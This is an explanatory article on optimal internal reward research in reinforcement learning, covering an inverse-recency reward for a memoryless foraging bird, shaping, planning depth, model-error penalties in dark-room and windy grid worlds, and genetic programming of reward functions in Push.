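The distances between the corridor ends determine the most that such an agent can earn. After a meal, the worm is equally likely to be at either of the other two ends. The bird's search order doesn't affect where later worms appear, so it should go to the nearer end first. From an outer end, the nearer one is the middle end, five moves away. If the worm is there, the bird eats on the sixth step. If not, it needs five more moves to reach the opposite outer end and eats on the eleventh step. From the middle end, both outer ends are five moves away, but going from one to the other takes six.

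| Corridor of the last meal | Worm at the first end searched | Worm at the second end searched | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top or bottom | 6 steps | 11 steps | 8.5 steps |
| Middle | 6 steps | 12 steps | 9 steps |

In the long run, each corridor supplies a third of the worms, so two-thirds of the searches begin in an outer corridor. The average time from one meal to the next is therefore

⅔ × 8.5 + ⅓ × 9 = 26/3 steps,

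which means 3/26, or about 0.1154, worms per step. The belief-state agent earned 0.1153 over runs of 200,000 steps. The difference corresponds to roughly 150 steps, which the agent could easily have spent learning its model.

At this rate, a bird would eat about 1,150 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moves at random eats about 5 per cent of that number, and the food-reward agent eats about 0.1 per cent. No reward can raise a bird's long-run rate in this world above 3/26 worms per step, because even an agent that remembers everything cannot know which of the two unvisited ends to search first.

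Sorg studied an agent without this memory to limit computation, since the set of possible beliefs is often much larger than the set of observations. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan had made a similar case in 1994, arguing that methods that estimate the hidden state usually rely on strong assumptions, such as knowing the number of states in advance, and may need a lot of data before their estimates are good enough to act on.

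The three corridors require very little memory, because the bird only has to record whether it has visited each end since its last meal. The designer of this bird could add those three yes-or-no entries to its state and let it plan with the food reward alone. Singh and colleagues left the state unchanged and searched for a different reward that could use a record of the bird's past actions, even though the bird's planning could not.

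## Hidden food in three corridors: the reward for actions not taken recently

To make the trapped bird explore systematically throughout its life, Singh and colleagues added a reward term that grows with the time since the bird last took the same action in the same place.

### The inverse-recency term

Every reward in their search has the form

r(s, a) = b_E · fed(s) + b_c · (1 − 1/c(s, a)).

Here fed(s) is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c(s, a) is the number of time steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The state is the bird's current observation. The first term of the formula is the designer reward, and the second is the inverse-recency term. The search chooses their weights, b_E and b_c. With b_E = 1 and b_c = 0, the formula gives the food-reward agent's reward.

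The best weights Singh and colleagues found were b_E = 0.147 and b_c = 0.989. With these weights, the recency part of the reward takes the following values:

| Steps since the bird last took this action here (c) | 1 − 1/c | Recency reward, 0.989 × (1 − 1/c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The bird gets no reward from this term for an action it has only just taken. The term recovers most of its value within the next ten steps and then hardly changes, rising by less than 0.05 between 20 and 1,000 steps.

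Singh and colleagues write that a reward for actions not taken recently "emerges" in the best reward function. However, the search covered only two terms, food and this one, and the researchers had picked this one because they expected it to produce the exploration they wanted. The search could have rejected the term by giving it a weight of zero or less, but the weight it found was nearly seven times that of food.

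### The way out of an empty corridor

Suppose the bird was last in the top corridor about twenty steps ago. It now walks in again, finds no worm at the end and steps back to the halfway square. The food-reward agent turns round at this point. With the new reward, the bird's observation is still the same as on the way in, but its possible moves now have different rewards:

| Square on the way out | Going back in | Leaving |
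|---|---|---|
| Halfway square | Right, last taken 2 steps ago: 0.49 | Left, last taken 20 steps ago: 0.94 |
| Corridor entrance | Right, last taken 4 steps ago: 0.74 | Down, last taken 20 steps ago: 0.94 |

The bird's planner also accounts for what follows each move, and going back in might lead to a meal. But a meal adds only 0.147, so even if the model predicted a worm at the end of the corridor with certainty, the meal would not make up for the difference of 0.45 on the halfway square. The bird therefore moves left, then down, and reaches the entrance of the middle corridor. It has not moved right or down from there recently, so the recency rewards for the two moves are nearly equal, and the chance of food can determine which move it makes.

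The same thing happens after a meal. Eating takes one extra step, so when the bird returns to the halfway square, three steps have passed since it last moved right. Moving right again would earn it 0.66, still well below the reward for leaving.

Sorg explains that the recency rewards change at each step, but each new plan assumes they will stay fixed. If the bird has not walked into a certain wall for twenty steps, it may plan to walk into that wall for the rest of its life, for a reward of 0.94 per step. After it does so once, the reward for doing it again drops to zero and the bird makes a different plan, so it keeps exploring.

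This example also shows a weakness of the term, which rewards useless actions as much as useful ones. When the bird is hungry and there is no worm on its square, there are 45 combinations of square and action. In 29 of them nothing happens, because a wall or the edge blocks the move or there is nothing to eat, but the term still rewards the bird for repeating each one from time to time. In later experiments Sorg added a version of the term that records how long ago the bird visited each square, whatever it did there. He reports that this version works better in the foraging world because it more directly describes a good way of exploring.

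### Why only the direction of the weights matters

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number multiplies every Q-value by that number, so the action with the highest value stays the same, and so does the bird's behaviour. The weights 0.147 and 0.989 are therefore equivalent to 1 and about 6.7. If the two weights are the coordinates of a point on a plane, only the point's direction from the origin affects behaviour.

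Singh and colleagues therefore searched only the circle of radius 1 around the origin, which reduces the search from two numbers to one angle. They sampled some parts of the circle more finely, based on the results. They tested the origin separately because it has no direction. At the origin, both weights are zero, so all actions are equally good and the bird moves at random.

The ratio between the weights determines how soon the bird will repeat an action to get a meal. Adding a constant to every reward does not change this planner's choices, so the inverse-recency term is equivalent to a penalty of 0.989/c for repeating an action. The penalty is 0.49 after two steps, 0.165 after six and 0.141 after seven, while a meal is worth 0.147. The bird should therefore be willing to repeat a single move after about seven steps if the model gives the worm a probability of one, and after about ten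 if the probability is two-thirds.

Sorg similarly explains that the recency weight is large because it has to both encourage exploration and outweigh the model's false predictions that food is nearby. The food weight still has to be positive, because otherwise a bird standing on a worm would eat only when eating happened to be the action it had neglected.

### How much the bird eats

Two publications report results for these weights. Singh and colleagues ran the bird for 10,000 steps in each of 200 sampled worlds. Sorg and colleagues averaged results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps and also tested the belief-state agent.

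| Agent | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms per step over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Food reward only | 1.086 | 0.0000086 |
| No reward (random movement) | 60.51 | 0.0060 |
| Food and inverse-recency reward | 408.70 | 0.0745 |
| Belief-state agent | not tested | 0.1153 |

In both evaluations, the bird with the recency reward eats far more than the other two memoryless birds. In the longer evaluation, it eats about 65 per cent as much as the belief-state agent, averaging 13.4 steps per worm compared with 8.7. The belief-state agent comes very close to the theoretical maximum of 3/26 worms per step.

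The two results for the recency reward do not agree well. The figure of 408.70 worms in 10,000 steps is only 0.041 per step, little more than half the rate in the longer runs. The reported margins of error, ±13.7 worms and ±0.0002 per step, are much too small for chance to account for this. Both publications describe the same world, planner and weights, and their results for random movement agree, but neither explains the difference. The difference affects how well the reward appears to make up for missing memory, because at the lower rate the bird earns only about 35 per cent of the maximum.

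### Sutton's exploration bonus

The idea of rewarding neglected actions comes from Richard Sutton, whom Singh and colleagues credit with using a similar feature earlier. His paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes agents that learn a model of a maze as they find their way through it, and use the model to rehearse imaginary steps between real ones. One of these agents, Dyna-Q+, receives an exploration bonus of ε√n, where n is the number of steps since it last tried an action in a given state and ε is a small constant. Like the bird's planner, it initially assumes that an untried action leaves everything unchanged.

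Sutton tested the bonus in mazes that changed during the experiment. In one, the agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long route to the goal, and then a shortcut opened while the long route stayed available. Only Dyna-Q+, the agent with the bonus, found the shortcut. An otherwise similar agent without the bonus kept using the long route because it still led to the goal. In another maze, the short route closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Agents with and without the bonus found the new route, because the old one had stopped producing reward.

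The bonus made Dyna-Q+ earn slightly less than the others before the shortcut opened, because the agent kept checking routes it already knew. Sutton notes that in a maze that never changes, Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse than the same agent without the bonus. He suggests that a higher-level learning process could adjust ε to suit how changeable the world is. The reward search does something similar for the bird, but between lifetimes rather than during them.

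The rules of the bird's world stay the same, but to an agent that cannot remember where it has looked, the world resembles one of Sutton's changing mazes, because the same move into the same corridor sometimes leads to a worm and sometimes does not. The food's location changes after every meal, so rechecking old places is always worthwhile.

Sutton's bonus also differs in that it keeps growing, and an action neglected for 400 steps has twice the bonus of one neglected for 100. The inverse-recency term is almost the same for these two actions, at 0.9975 and 0.99. It mainly discourages the bird from repeating what it did in the last few steps, which is what the bird needs at the halfway square.

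### Exploration that never ends

In most reinforcement learning, the agent explores until it has learned how its environment works and then exploits what it has learned. Many exploration bonuses therefore shrink with experience. In Kolter and Ng's 2009 method, for example, the bonus is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. After a thousand tries, the bonus is almost zero, and the agent is left with the designer's reward.

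A fading bonus would make the bird visit all three corridors early in life, but once the bonus had faded, the bird would again plan from misleading averages.

The inverse-recency reward for an action resets each time the bird takes it and then grows back. An action not taken for twenty steps has a recency reward of 0.94, whether at step 100 or step 100,000. Sorg and colleagues conclude from their foraging worlds that some bounded agents do best to explore persistently and never settle, whereas earlier theoretical work on exploration had concentrated on how fast an agent settles into good behaviour.

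### Why shaping cannot do the same

Potential-based shaping, the safe way of adding to a reward, cannot help this bird. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the additional reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a designer wants to draw the bird to the corridor ends and gives these squares a potential of 1 and all others 0. Stepping from the halfway square to the end then adds a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Stepping back adds 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds nothing. Whatever the bird does, the additional rewards over an endless future sum to −Φ(s), where s is its starting state, so they cannot make one course of action better than another.

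Adding the shaping term to every reward does not change how the bird's planner ranks the actions in a state. If Q(s, a) solves the original equation for the Q-values, then Q(s, a) − Φ(s) solves the new one. The value of every action in a state changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same. This is true of any learned model, however inaccurate. A food-reward agent with shaping would therefore go in and out of its empty corridor just as it did before, and the actions that were all tied before the first meal would remain tied.

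Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values, so it can speed up agents that learn their Q-values gradually. The bird does not get this benefit because starting values make no difference to its planner. Singh and colleagues conclude that this agent needs a lasting change in behaviour, which shaping rewards cannot produce.

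Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of hand-made rewards to additions that do not come from a potential, and they proved that any such addition may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the world. The inverse-recency term carries this risk too, since a bird with too little weight on food could tour the corridors without eating. Singh and colleagues guard against this by simulating each pair of weights and counting the worms eaten, but this protects the designer only in worlds like the simulated ones.

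### Does the reward simply provide the missing memory?

One could object that the bird with the recency reward has a form of memory, because its reward depends on a record of when it last took each of five actions under each of 15 observations, or 75 numbers. The bird with the food reward does not use such a record. The comparison therefore changes both what the bird is rewarded for and what past information can influence its choices.

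In this world, a record of recent visits is also nearly as good as the full belief state that the bird lacks, provided the bird can use it well. An idealised bird that always goes next to the corridor end it visited longest ago would circle through the three ends in a fixed order. After a meal it would check both other ends before returning, so it would never enter a corridor that it could have known to be empty. One circuit takes 16 moves and yields two worms on average, which take two more steps to eat. The rate is therefore 2/18, or about 0.111 worms per step, which is 96 per cent of the maximum. The bird in the experiment reached about two-thirds of this rate.

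Singh and colleagues would accept most of this description, since they place the record outside the agent, in the internal part of the environment. By that definition the agent has no memory, but this does not answer the objection, because the designer has to build both parts.

A better reply is that the record is easier to use in the reward than in the state. If the bird had the 75 numbers in its state, its model would need separate counts for every combination of their values, far more than it could ever fill. When the numbers are part of the reward, the model still has only its 15 observations, and the planner only has to look up a current value for each action.

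That reply is weaker for these corridors, where three yes-or-no entries would be enough. But to choose those entries, a designer has to know that worms appear only at the ends and move after each meal. The inverse-recency term can be used without knowing this, and a designer could use it unchanged on another grid, because it depends only on states, actions and time. This generality is an advantage, but it also leads the bird to take useless steps, such as walking into walls.

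The bird's planner can also look up the reward of every action before choosing one, so on the halfway square it can tell that turning back will bring only 0.49. An agent that discovers its reward only after acting, as in plain Q-learning, would have to turn back to find this out, and would then mix the low reward into the same Q-value that it uses on the way in. The planner's result therefore does not show that the same term would help a memoryless Q-learning agent as much.

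Neither publication tests a bird with the food reward and a small record of visited corridor ends in its state, an experiment that would settle the matter. The belief-state agent comes closest, and it ate about 55 per cent more than the bird with the recency reward. The results support the limited claim that the reward can supply much of the missing information when a designer cannot or does not want to enlarge the agent's state. They do not show that the reward is a better place for memory than the state, or whether the effort of searching for a reward would be better spent on improving the agent.

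### Is the food-reward agent too weak a comparison?

In the 10,000-step runs, the agent with the recency reward ate 376 times as much as the agent with the food reward. Singh and colleagues describe an improvement of several orders of magnitude. The ratio is this large mainly because the food-reward agent explores only by breaking ties and usually gets stuck after one meal. The ratio therefore grows with the length of the experiment, reaching about 8,700 over 200,000 steps.

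Random movement is a more informative baseline. The bird with the recency reward ate about 6.8 times as much as the random bird in the shorter evaluation and about 12 times as much in the longer one. This comparison also fits the optimal reward problem, because the random bird is the same agent with both weights set to zero. With no reward, the agent would have eaten 60 worms per life, so much of the factor of 376 comes from removing a harmful reward.

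The margin is smaller still against the memoryless bird that moves at random but wastes no steps. That bird would find 229 worms in 10,000 steps. The recency reward beats it by a factor of about 1.8 in the shorter evaluation and 3.3 in the longer one.

The original comparison is defensible because it holds the agent fixed and changes only the reward, as the optimal reward problem requires. Most designers would also have chosen the food reward, and adding the usual occasional random action would hardly have helped. The factor of 376 is a fair measure of how much worse this particular planner does with the conventional reward than with the new one, but a poor measure of how well the bird searches under the new reward.

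## How the gain changes with the agent's limits: planning depth, a dark room and a wind

A different reward raised the memoryless bird's score from almost nothing to about 65 per cent of a belief-state agent's. Sorg and colleagues attribute such gains to agents' limits in general, not only missing memory. If they are right, a new reward should also help agents with other limits, and should stop helping once the limit is gone. They tested this by varying how far a bird plans ahead and by placing it in two worlds that its model cannot represent correctly.

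### Six types of agent

Sorg and colleagues define six agents, each the best a designer could get from a certain range of choices. Here, an agent's "parameters" are its learning rate, its planning depth and everything else about it except its reward.

| | Parameters fixed in advance | Best parameters within the limits | Best parameters without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer reward | A | B | C |
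| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

A is the usual agent in reinforcement learning, whose designer picks the parameters from experience and gives it the designer reward. B has the same reward and the best parameters the available computing power allows. C may be any agent. D, E and F have the best internal reward as well.

Giving a designer more options cannot make the best available agent worse, so scores never fall from left to right or from top to bottom in the table. The size of the differences does not follow from the definitions. The paper mainly claims that E often scores strictly higher than B, so a new reward recovers part of the score lost to the agent's limits.

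An internal reward should bring no gain when the agent has no limits. The unbounded set contains every possible rule for choosing actions from the agent's history, so an agent with the designer reward can do whatever F does, and C must score as well as F. The 2010 paper conjectures this but prints it as a tie between E and F. Its reason, that unbounded agents can already maximise the designer reward, supports a tie between C and F. A tie between E and F would be a much stronger claim, because it would mean that the right reward makes up for any limit. Sorg's thesis drops the agents with fixed parameters and states the tie between C and F as a fact.

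The experiments compare A with an approximation of D, which has the same parameters as A and the best reward the search found. None compares B with E, because finding the best parameters is intractable for any rich set of agents. Sorg argues that the first comparison is enough, because a single parameter setting is itself a bounded set, and within that set A and B are the same agent. This establishes the claim in principle, but a designer who can change the parameters would still want to know whether a better setting would have helped as much as the new reward.

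The experiment that comes closest to an answer uses Acrobot, a standard control problem in which a Q-learning agent swings a two-part arm until its tip passes a set height. A reward based on the tip's height outperformed the designer's reward at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest. From many starting resolutions, changing the reward could help more than changing the resolution.

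### How far ahead the bird plans

For the planning experiment, Sorg and colleagues kept the three corridors but let the bird see the worm from every square. Its observation now serves as a full state. The limit is the planning depth d, the number of steps that the bird looks ahead:

Q_d(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q_{d−1}(s′, b), with Q_0 = 0.

At depth 0, all actions have the same value, so the bird moves at random. At greater depths, it takes the action with the highest Q_d and breaks ties at random. Sorg notes that the discount has a special use in short plans because, without it, a meal now and a meal on the last planned step would have the same value, and the bird could keep putting the meal off.

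A bird that always walks straight to the worm sets the ceiling for this world. In the long run, it makes the two five-move trips between neighbouring corridor ends and the six-move trip between the outer ones equally often, so a trip takes (5 + 5 + 6)/3 = 16/3 moves on average. Eating takes one more step, which makes 19/3 steps per worm, or

3/19 ≈ 0.158 worms per step.

With the worm hidden, the ceiling was 3/26, or about 0.115. Seeing the worm is therefore worth up to 37 per cent more food.

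The bird has to plan eight steps ahead to reach this ceiling with the food reward. The farthest worm takes six moves to reach and one step to eat, and the reward for being satiated comes one step later. A worm n moves away therefore requires planning n + 2 steps ahead. If the worm is too far away for the bird's planning depth, every action looks equally good, and the bird wanders at random until it comes within range.

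The cost of this wandering can be worked out in the same way as the 165 steps per worm for the random bird. Assuming that the bird has finished learning its model, the food reward yields the following calculated rates:

| Planning depth | Steps per worm | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 165 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 121 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 82 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 0.075 |
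| 7 | 7.7 | 0.130 |
| 8 or more | 6.3 | 0.158 |

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights on food and on the inverse-recency term. They ran each bird for 200,000 steps in 200 trials. At depth 0, the new reward made no difference because the bird never uses its reward. From depth 8 on, the food-reward bird can always plan a route to the worm, and no other reward did better.

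Between these extremes, the gain was large. When the worm is out of range, the inverse-recency term makes the bird tour the corridors instead of wandering. At some depths, a bird with the searched reward ate at least as much as a food-reward bird that planned two levels deeper. For a food-reward bird with a depth of 2 to 5, planning two levels deeper multiplies the calculated catch rate by 2.5 to 3.6.

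As planning depth increases, the gain therefore rises from zero to a maximum at an intermediate depth, then falls back to zero. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other limits, because a better reward is of little use both to an agent that can hardly act on its reward and to an agent without limits.

How much computation two more levels of planning take depends on how the planner works. If it traces every sequence of actions, each level multiplies the number of sequences by five, so two levels take about 25 times as much computation. But a planner can also update the values of all states once per level, a method that Sorg describes for small worlds. The corridors have only 33 states, so a designer could have the agent plan to depth 8 with little computation and keep the food reward. Using an internal reward to avoid deeper planning is therefore attractive only in worlds too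 large for this method.

### Shaping can repair a short plan

Potential-based shaping could not help the memoryless bird, but it can help a bird that plans only a few steps ahead. Over d planned steps, the shaping rewards add up to

γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s_0),

where s_0 is the current state and s_d the state in which the plan ends. The first part vanishes in an endless plan, but in a short one it remains and favours plans that end in a state with a high potential. A potential that rises towards the worm would draw the bird in the right direction even when the worm is out of range.

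Sorg shows that if Φ is the true value of each state, shaping corrects exactly for everything the plan leaves out, so no other reward can do better for an agent whose only limit is its planning depth. But a designer who knows the true values has already solved the problem, whereas the inverse-recency term does not require knowing them.

The benefit of deeper planning also depends on a good model. Sorg later combined the two limits in a version of the corridors with a hidden worm and unreliable movement. Food-reward birds that planned several steps ahead did worse there than those that looked only one step ahead. The one-step birds ate when they stood on a worm and otherwise moved more or less at random, so they avoided return trips to places where they remembered finding food.

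### The dark room

In the dark-room world, the bird can plan ahead without limit and always sees the worm, which alternates between the top-right and bottom-right corners. A dark room in the middle of the grid covers two squares that the bird's location sensor cannot tell apart. One move in ten fails and sends the bird in a random direction.

The limit is in the bird's model, which predicts the bird's next location, the worm's next location and the bird's hunger separately and multiplies the three probabilities. To reduce counting, each prediction uses only some parts of the bird's current observation. Sorg and colleagues chose these parts to suit the original corridors with a visible worm. The bird's current square and action are enough to predict its next square there, but not in the dark room, where the bird could be on either of two squares.

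A food-reward bird trying to get from the top to the bottom repeatedly enters the dark room and comes out on the side where it went in. Its counts combine exits from both dark squares, so its model predicts that leaving the room will sometimes put the bird at the top and sometimes at the bottom. The planner therefore treats the room as a shortcut that works some of the time. To get through, the bird must first move from one dark square to the other, which it does not learn to do.

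With the food reward, the bird ate 0.0138 worms per step, or one every 72 steps. That is about three times the rate of random movement, 0.0044, so the food reward trapped this bird less completely than it trapped the memoryless one. Unreliable movement probably helps, since a failed move can carry the bird across the room. The reported margin of error is about 30 times as wide as with the searched reward, which suggests that some birds fared much better than others.

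### Penalising bad predictions

The new reward has three parts: food, a model-error term and a visit-count term. The model-error term measures how badly the bird predicts the result of an action. For each possible outcome of each of its three predictions, the bird keeps a running error μ, which starts at zero. After every step, it updates the errors that apply to its situation and action:

μ ← μ + 0.1 (δ − μ).

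For the outcome that occurred, δ is 1 minus the model's predicted probability. For any outcome that did not occur, δ is the negative of its predicted probability. The model-error term is the average of μ² over the three predictions.

This formula distinguishes errors in the model from chance in the world. Suppose a move succeeds nine times out of ten and the model predicts a success probability of 0.9. The error is +0.1 on each success and −0.9 on each failure, which averages zero. Chance still makes μ fluctuate, so μ² averages about 0.005 in the long run. Sorg and colleagues made movement unreliable to show that the term can make this distinction.

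Suppose the model gives even odds on where the bird will leave the dark room, but the bird comes out at the top ten times in a row. If we ignore the model's small changes during these exits, each error is +0.5. The running error rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 0.33, and its square is about 0.11, more than twenty times the value for the correctly predicted move.

Every bird starts with a bad model, so a penalty on model error alone might make it avoid a place before learning anything about it. The visit-count term offsets this by rewarding actions that the bird has rarely tried. Its basic form is 1/(n + 1), again averaged over the three predictions, where n is the number of times the bird has taken the action in that situation. The term is 1 before the first try, 0.1 after nine tries and 0.01 after ninety-nine. Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus fades in the same way.

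The search gave food a weight of 0.267, model error a weight of −0.963 and the visit count a weight of 0.047. In the ten-exit example, the penalty is about 0.034 per exit, or an eighth of the value of a meal. An untried action starts with a bonus of about a sixth of a meal. A running error changes only when the bird repeats the action in the same situation, so the penalty for returning to the room remains once the bird stays away, but the visit bonus stops mattering for actions the bird takes regularly.

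With this reward, the bird takes the long way round the dark room and eats 0.0895 worms per step, 6.5 times as much as with the food reward. The best agent that avoids the room eats 0.0903, so the new reward closes about 99 per cent of the gap between the food reward and that agent. An agent could eat more than 0.0903 in this world by walking through the room. Sorg points out that a belief-state agent would probably do this by keeping track of which dark square it was on. He did not build one, so the experiment does not measure how much food the bird loses by taking the detour.

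### The wind

In the windy world, the worm alternates between two places, and a fan stands in the middle of the bottom row, on the short route between them. The fan always blows away from the worm. When the bird is on the fan's square, its action fails with probability 0.95 and the wind pushes it back. In the remaining cases the action still has the usual one-in-ten chance of failing, so an attempt to push through succeeds about once in 22 tries.

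The bird can observe everything that matters here, including where the worm is. Its model is wrong because it predicts the bird's next location without using the worm's location. The counts for the fan's square combine times when the wind blew left with times when it blew right, so the model predicts that the wind will sometimes help. The wind never helps, because it always blows against a bird on its way to the worm.

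A bird rewarded for food tries to force its way past the fan and eats 0.0335 worms per step, or about one every 30 steps. With the best reward from a new search over the same three terms, the bird walks around the fan and eats 0.0806 worms per step, or about one every 12 steps. The best agent that takes the long way round eats 0.0826.

The new reward again closes about 96 per cent of the gap, but a designer who understood the problem could also repair the model. Using the worm's location to help predict the bird's next location would only double the number of situations to count. The reward is more useful when the designer does not know in advance which predictions will fail.

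### Exchanging rewards between the two worlds

Sorg and colleagues also ran each world's best reward in the other world, and tried a third reward with rounded weights in both.

| Reward | Weights (food, model error, visit count) | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Food only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found in the dark room | 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
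| Best found in the wind | 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25, −1, 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that takes the detour | n/a | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The wind reward does as well in the dark room as the reward found there, within the margin of error. In the wind, the dark-room reward earns 3 per cent less than the wind reward, but still more than twice as much as the food reward. The exact weights evidently matter little in these worlds.

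The rounded reward adds less evidence than it seems to, because only the ratios between the weights matter and its ratios lie between those of two rewards that already worked in both worlds. Model error weighs 3.6 times as much as food in the dark-room reward, 4 times as much in the rounded reward and 4.5 times as much in the wind reward. The visit-count weight is 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 times the food weight, in the same order.

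Sorg gives a reason to expect the reward to transfer to new worlds. The weights do not refer to any particular square, so the same reward leads a bird away from a dark room in one world and from a fan in another, depending on where the bird's predictions fail. A list of good actions for each square would be useless in a new world. Rewards transferred poorly between learning agents in Booth and colleagues' retest of the hungry-thirsty world, but in Sorg's case the agent stays the same and only its surroundings change. This difference fits the idea that a good reward is matched to an agent's weaknesses.

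The test is narrow because both worlds contain a short route that the bird predicts badly and a longer one that it predicts well, and avoiding the short route is a good strategy in both. If the worm could be reached only through the dark room, a bird with the same heavy penalty might stay away from its food. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary.

### Which term repairs which limit

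| Limit | With the food reward, the bird | Helpful terms | With the new reward, the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short planning depth | wanders until the worm is in range | inverse-recency | tours the corridors |
| No memory of where it has looked | returns to places where it found food | inverse-recency | tours the corridors |
| Two squares look the same | enters and leaves the dark room on the same side | model-error and visit-count | goes round the room |
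| Model ignores the cause of the wind | pushes against the wind | model-error and visit-count | goes round the fan |

The memoryless bird's exploration reward must not fade, whereas a bird that sees the worm but misjudges the way there needs to explore only until it has a usable model. After that, it needs a reason to avoid the places where the model fails.

Sorg and colleagues chose the terms for each experiment to suit its limit and did not swap them between experiments. The results show that each term helps with its own limit, but not that another would have failed. The model-error term would probably not have got the memoryless bird unstuck. The bird's mistake is to count on many further attempts, and a measure of one-step errors would hardly detect this, because the bird's prediction for its next visit to an empty corridor soon becomes almost correct. In the dark room, the inverse-recency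 term might break the bird's habit of going in and out, but it would also keep sending the bird back to a place it does best to avoid.

The severity of a limit can also change which behaviour the best reward encourages. In the Fish-or-Bait world, Sorg varied ε, the share of random actions. The more often the agent acted at random, the longer its life had to be before the best reward switched from rewarding worms to rewarding fish. One of the six actions available to an agent carrying a worm to the fish is to eat the worm, so it eats its bait by accident on about 1.7 per cent of steps at ε = 0.1 and about 8.3 per cent at ε = 0.5. These accidents make fishing harder to learn, so the agent needs a longer life before rewarding fish is better than rewarding the easier behaviour.

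In theory, a sufficiently detailed reward can correct any wrong model. Suppose a designer wants the planner to arrive at certain action values C(s, a). Sorg shows that it is enough to set

r(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max C(s′, b),

where T is the planner's own model, however inaccurate. The planner adds the second part back when it computes its Q-values and ends up with exactly C. This requires a separate reward for every combination of observation and action, and a designer who could fill in such a table correctly would already know how the agent should behave.

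Sorg tested a table of rewards for each observation and action with birds whose fixed model left out the walls between the corridors. The birds could see the worm, and a learning method adjusted their rewards as they foraged. They eventually foraged as well as possible at every planning depth tested, although learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. When he hid the worm, birds with this kind of table did poorly because their rewards didn't depend on where they had already looked. Birds that planned at least two steps ahead did much better with rewards based on how long ago they had visited a square or taken an action there.

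## Genetic programming in the hungry-thirsty world

In the searches described so far, researchers chose in advance which terms a reward could contain, and the computer only set the numbers. Scott Niekum, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts, worked with Andrew Barto and Lee Spector of Hampshire College to have the computer write the reward function itself. They returned to the hungry-thirsty world, where an agent has to keep drinking in order to eat. The agent's observation serves as a full state, so the agent doesn't need to remember where it has looked. These experiments therefore cannot show whether an evolved reward makes up for missing memory, although a better reward can help the agent learn faster or explore better during its limited life.

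### Why trying every reward does not scale

Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search tested 3,240 rewards, each defined by four numbers, which is equivalent to seven or eight possible values per number. A reward that can also depend on which of the 36 squares the agent occupies needs 144 numbers, four for each square. An equally fine search would have to test 3,240³⁶ rewards, or about 10¹²⁶. Even with only two possible values per number, there would be about 2 × 10⁴³ rewards to test.

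Short programs can describe many of these rewards. For example, the single rule "Subtract 0.04 when thirsty" sets a value for all 36 squares. A search through short programs therefore reaches regular rewards early and may never reach most of the irregular ones.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Singh and colleagues used their search to study where rewards come from and did not propose it as a way to solve difficult problems. He thought a search could solve such problems if it were efficient enough, so he chose genetic programming. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) give a fuller account in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. In a short follow-up, *Evolution of reward functions for reinforcement learning*, Niekum, Spector and Barto (2011) restate the idea and refer to the earlier article for results.

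### How a Push program computes a reward

Niekum used PushGP, a system that breeds programs in a language called Push. A Push program keeps its data on stacks, with a separate stack for each type of data, such as whole numbers, decimal numbers and true-or-false values. Each instruction takes the values it needs from the top of a stack and puts its result back on top. Because the types are kept apart, an instruction that adds decimals never takes a truth value by mistake. An instruction does nothing if its stack holds too few values.

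These rules suit a search that edits programs at random, because almost any sequence of Push instructions runs and returns something, although the result may be a bad reward. In most other programming languages, deleting or swapping a few instructions usually produces a program that will not run.

The following program, made up for illustration, uses only decimal numbers. "Hungry" and "thirsty" put 1 on the stack if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table shows the stack when the agent is hungry and thirsty.

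| Instruction | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hungry | 0.5, 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.5, 1, 0.51 |
| multiply | 0.5, 0.51 |
| subtract | −0.01 |
| thirsty | −0.01, 1 |
| 0.04 | −0.01, 1, 0.04 |
| multiply | −0.01, 0.04 |
| subtract | −0.05 |

The number left on top, −0.05, is the agent's reward for this step. If the agent is hungry but not thirsty, the program returns −0.01. If the agent has just eaten, the program returns 0.5, or 0.46 if the agent is also thirsty. The best reward from the exhaustive search has the same two values for a hungry agent.

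Small edits to this program can have large effects. Without its last instruction, the program leaves 0.04 on top of the stack when the agent is thirsty and 0 when the agent is not, so it rewards thirst. If the first instruction is removed instead, the first "subtract" has only one number available and does nothing. The program then returns 0.51 when the agent is hungry but not thirsty and 0 when it has just eaten and is not thirsty, so the agent does best by never eating.

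### One generation

*Automatic Programming of Agents by Genetic Programming* (Spector, 2001) describes the loop that such a search follows. The search starts with a population of random programs and measures how good each one is. If none is good enough, it applies genetic operators to produce a new population and measures again.

In the hungry-thirsty world, the search scores a program much as the earlier searches scored a candidate reward. Q-learning agents use the program's output as their reward, and the program's fitness is the number of steps on which the agents are not hungry, summed over several sampled worlds.

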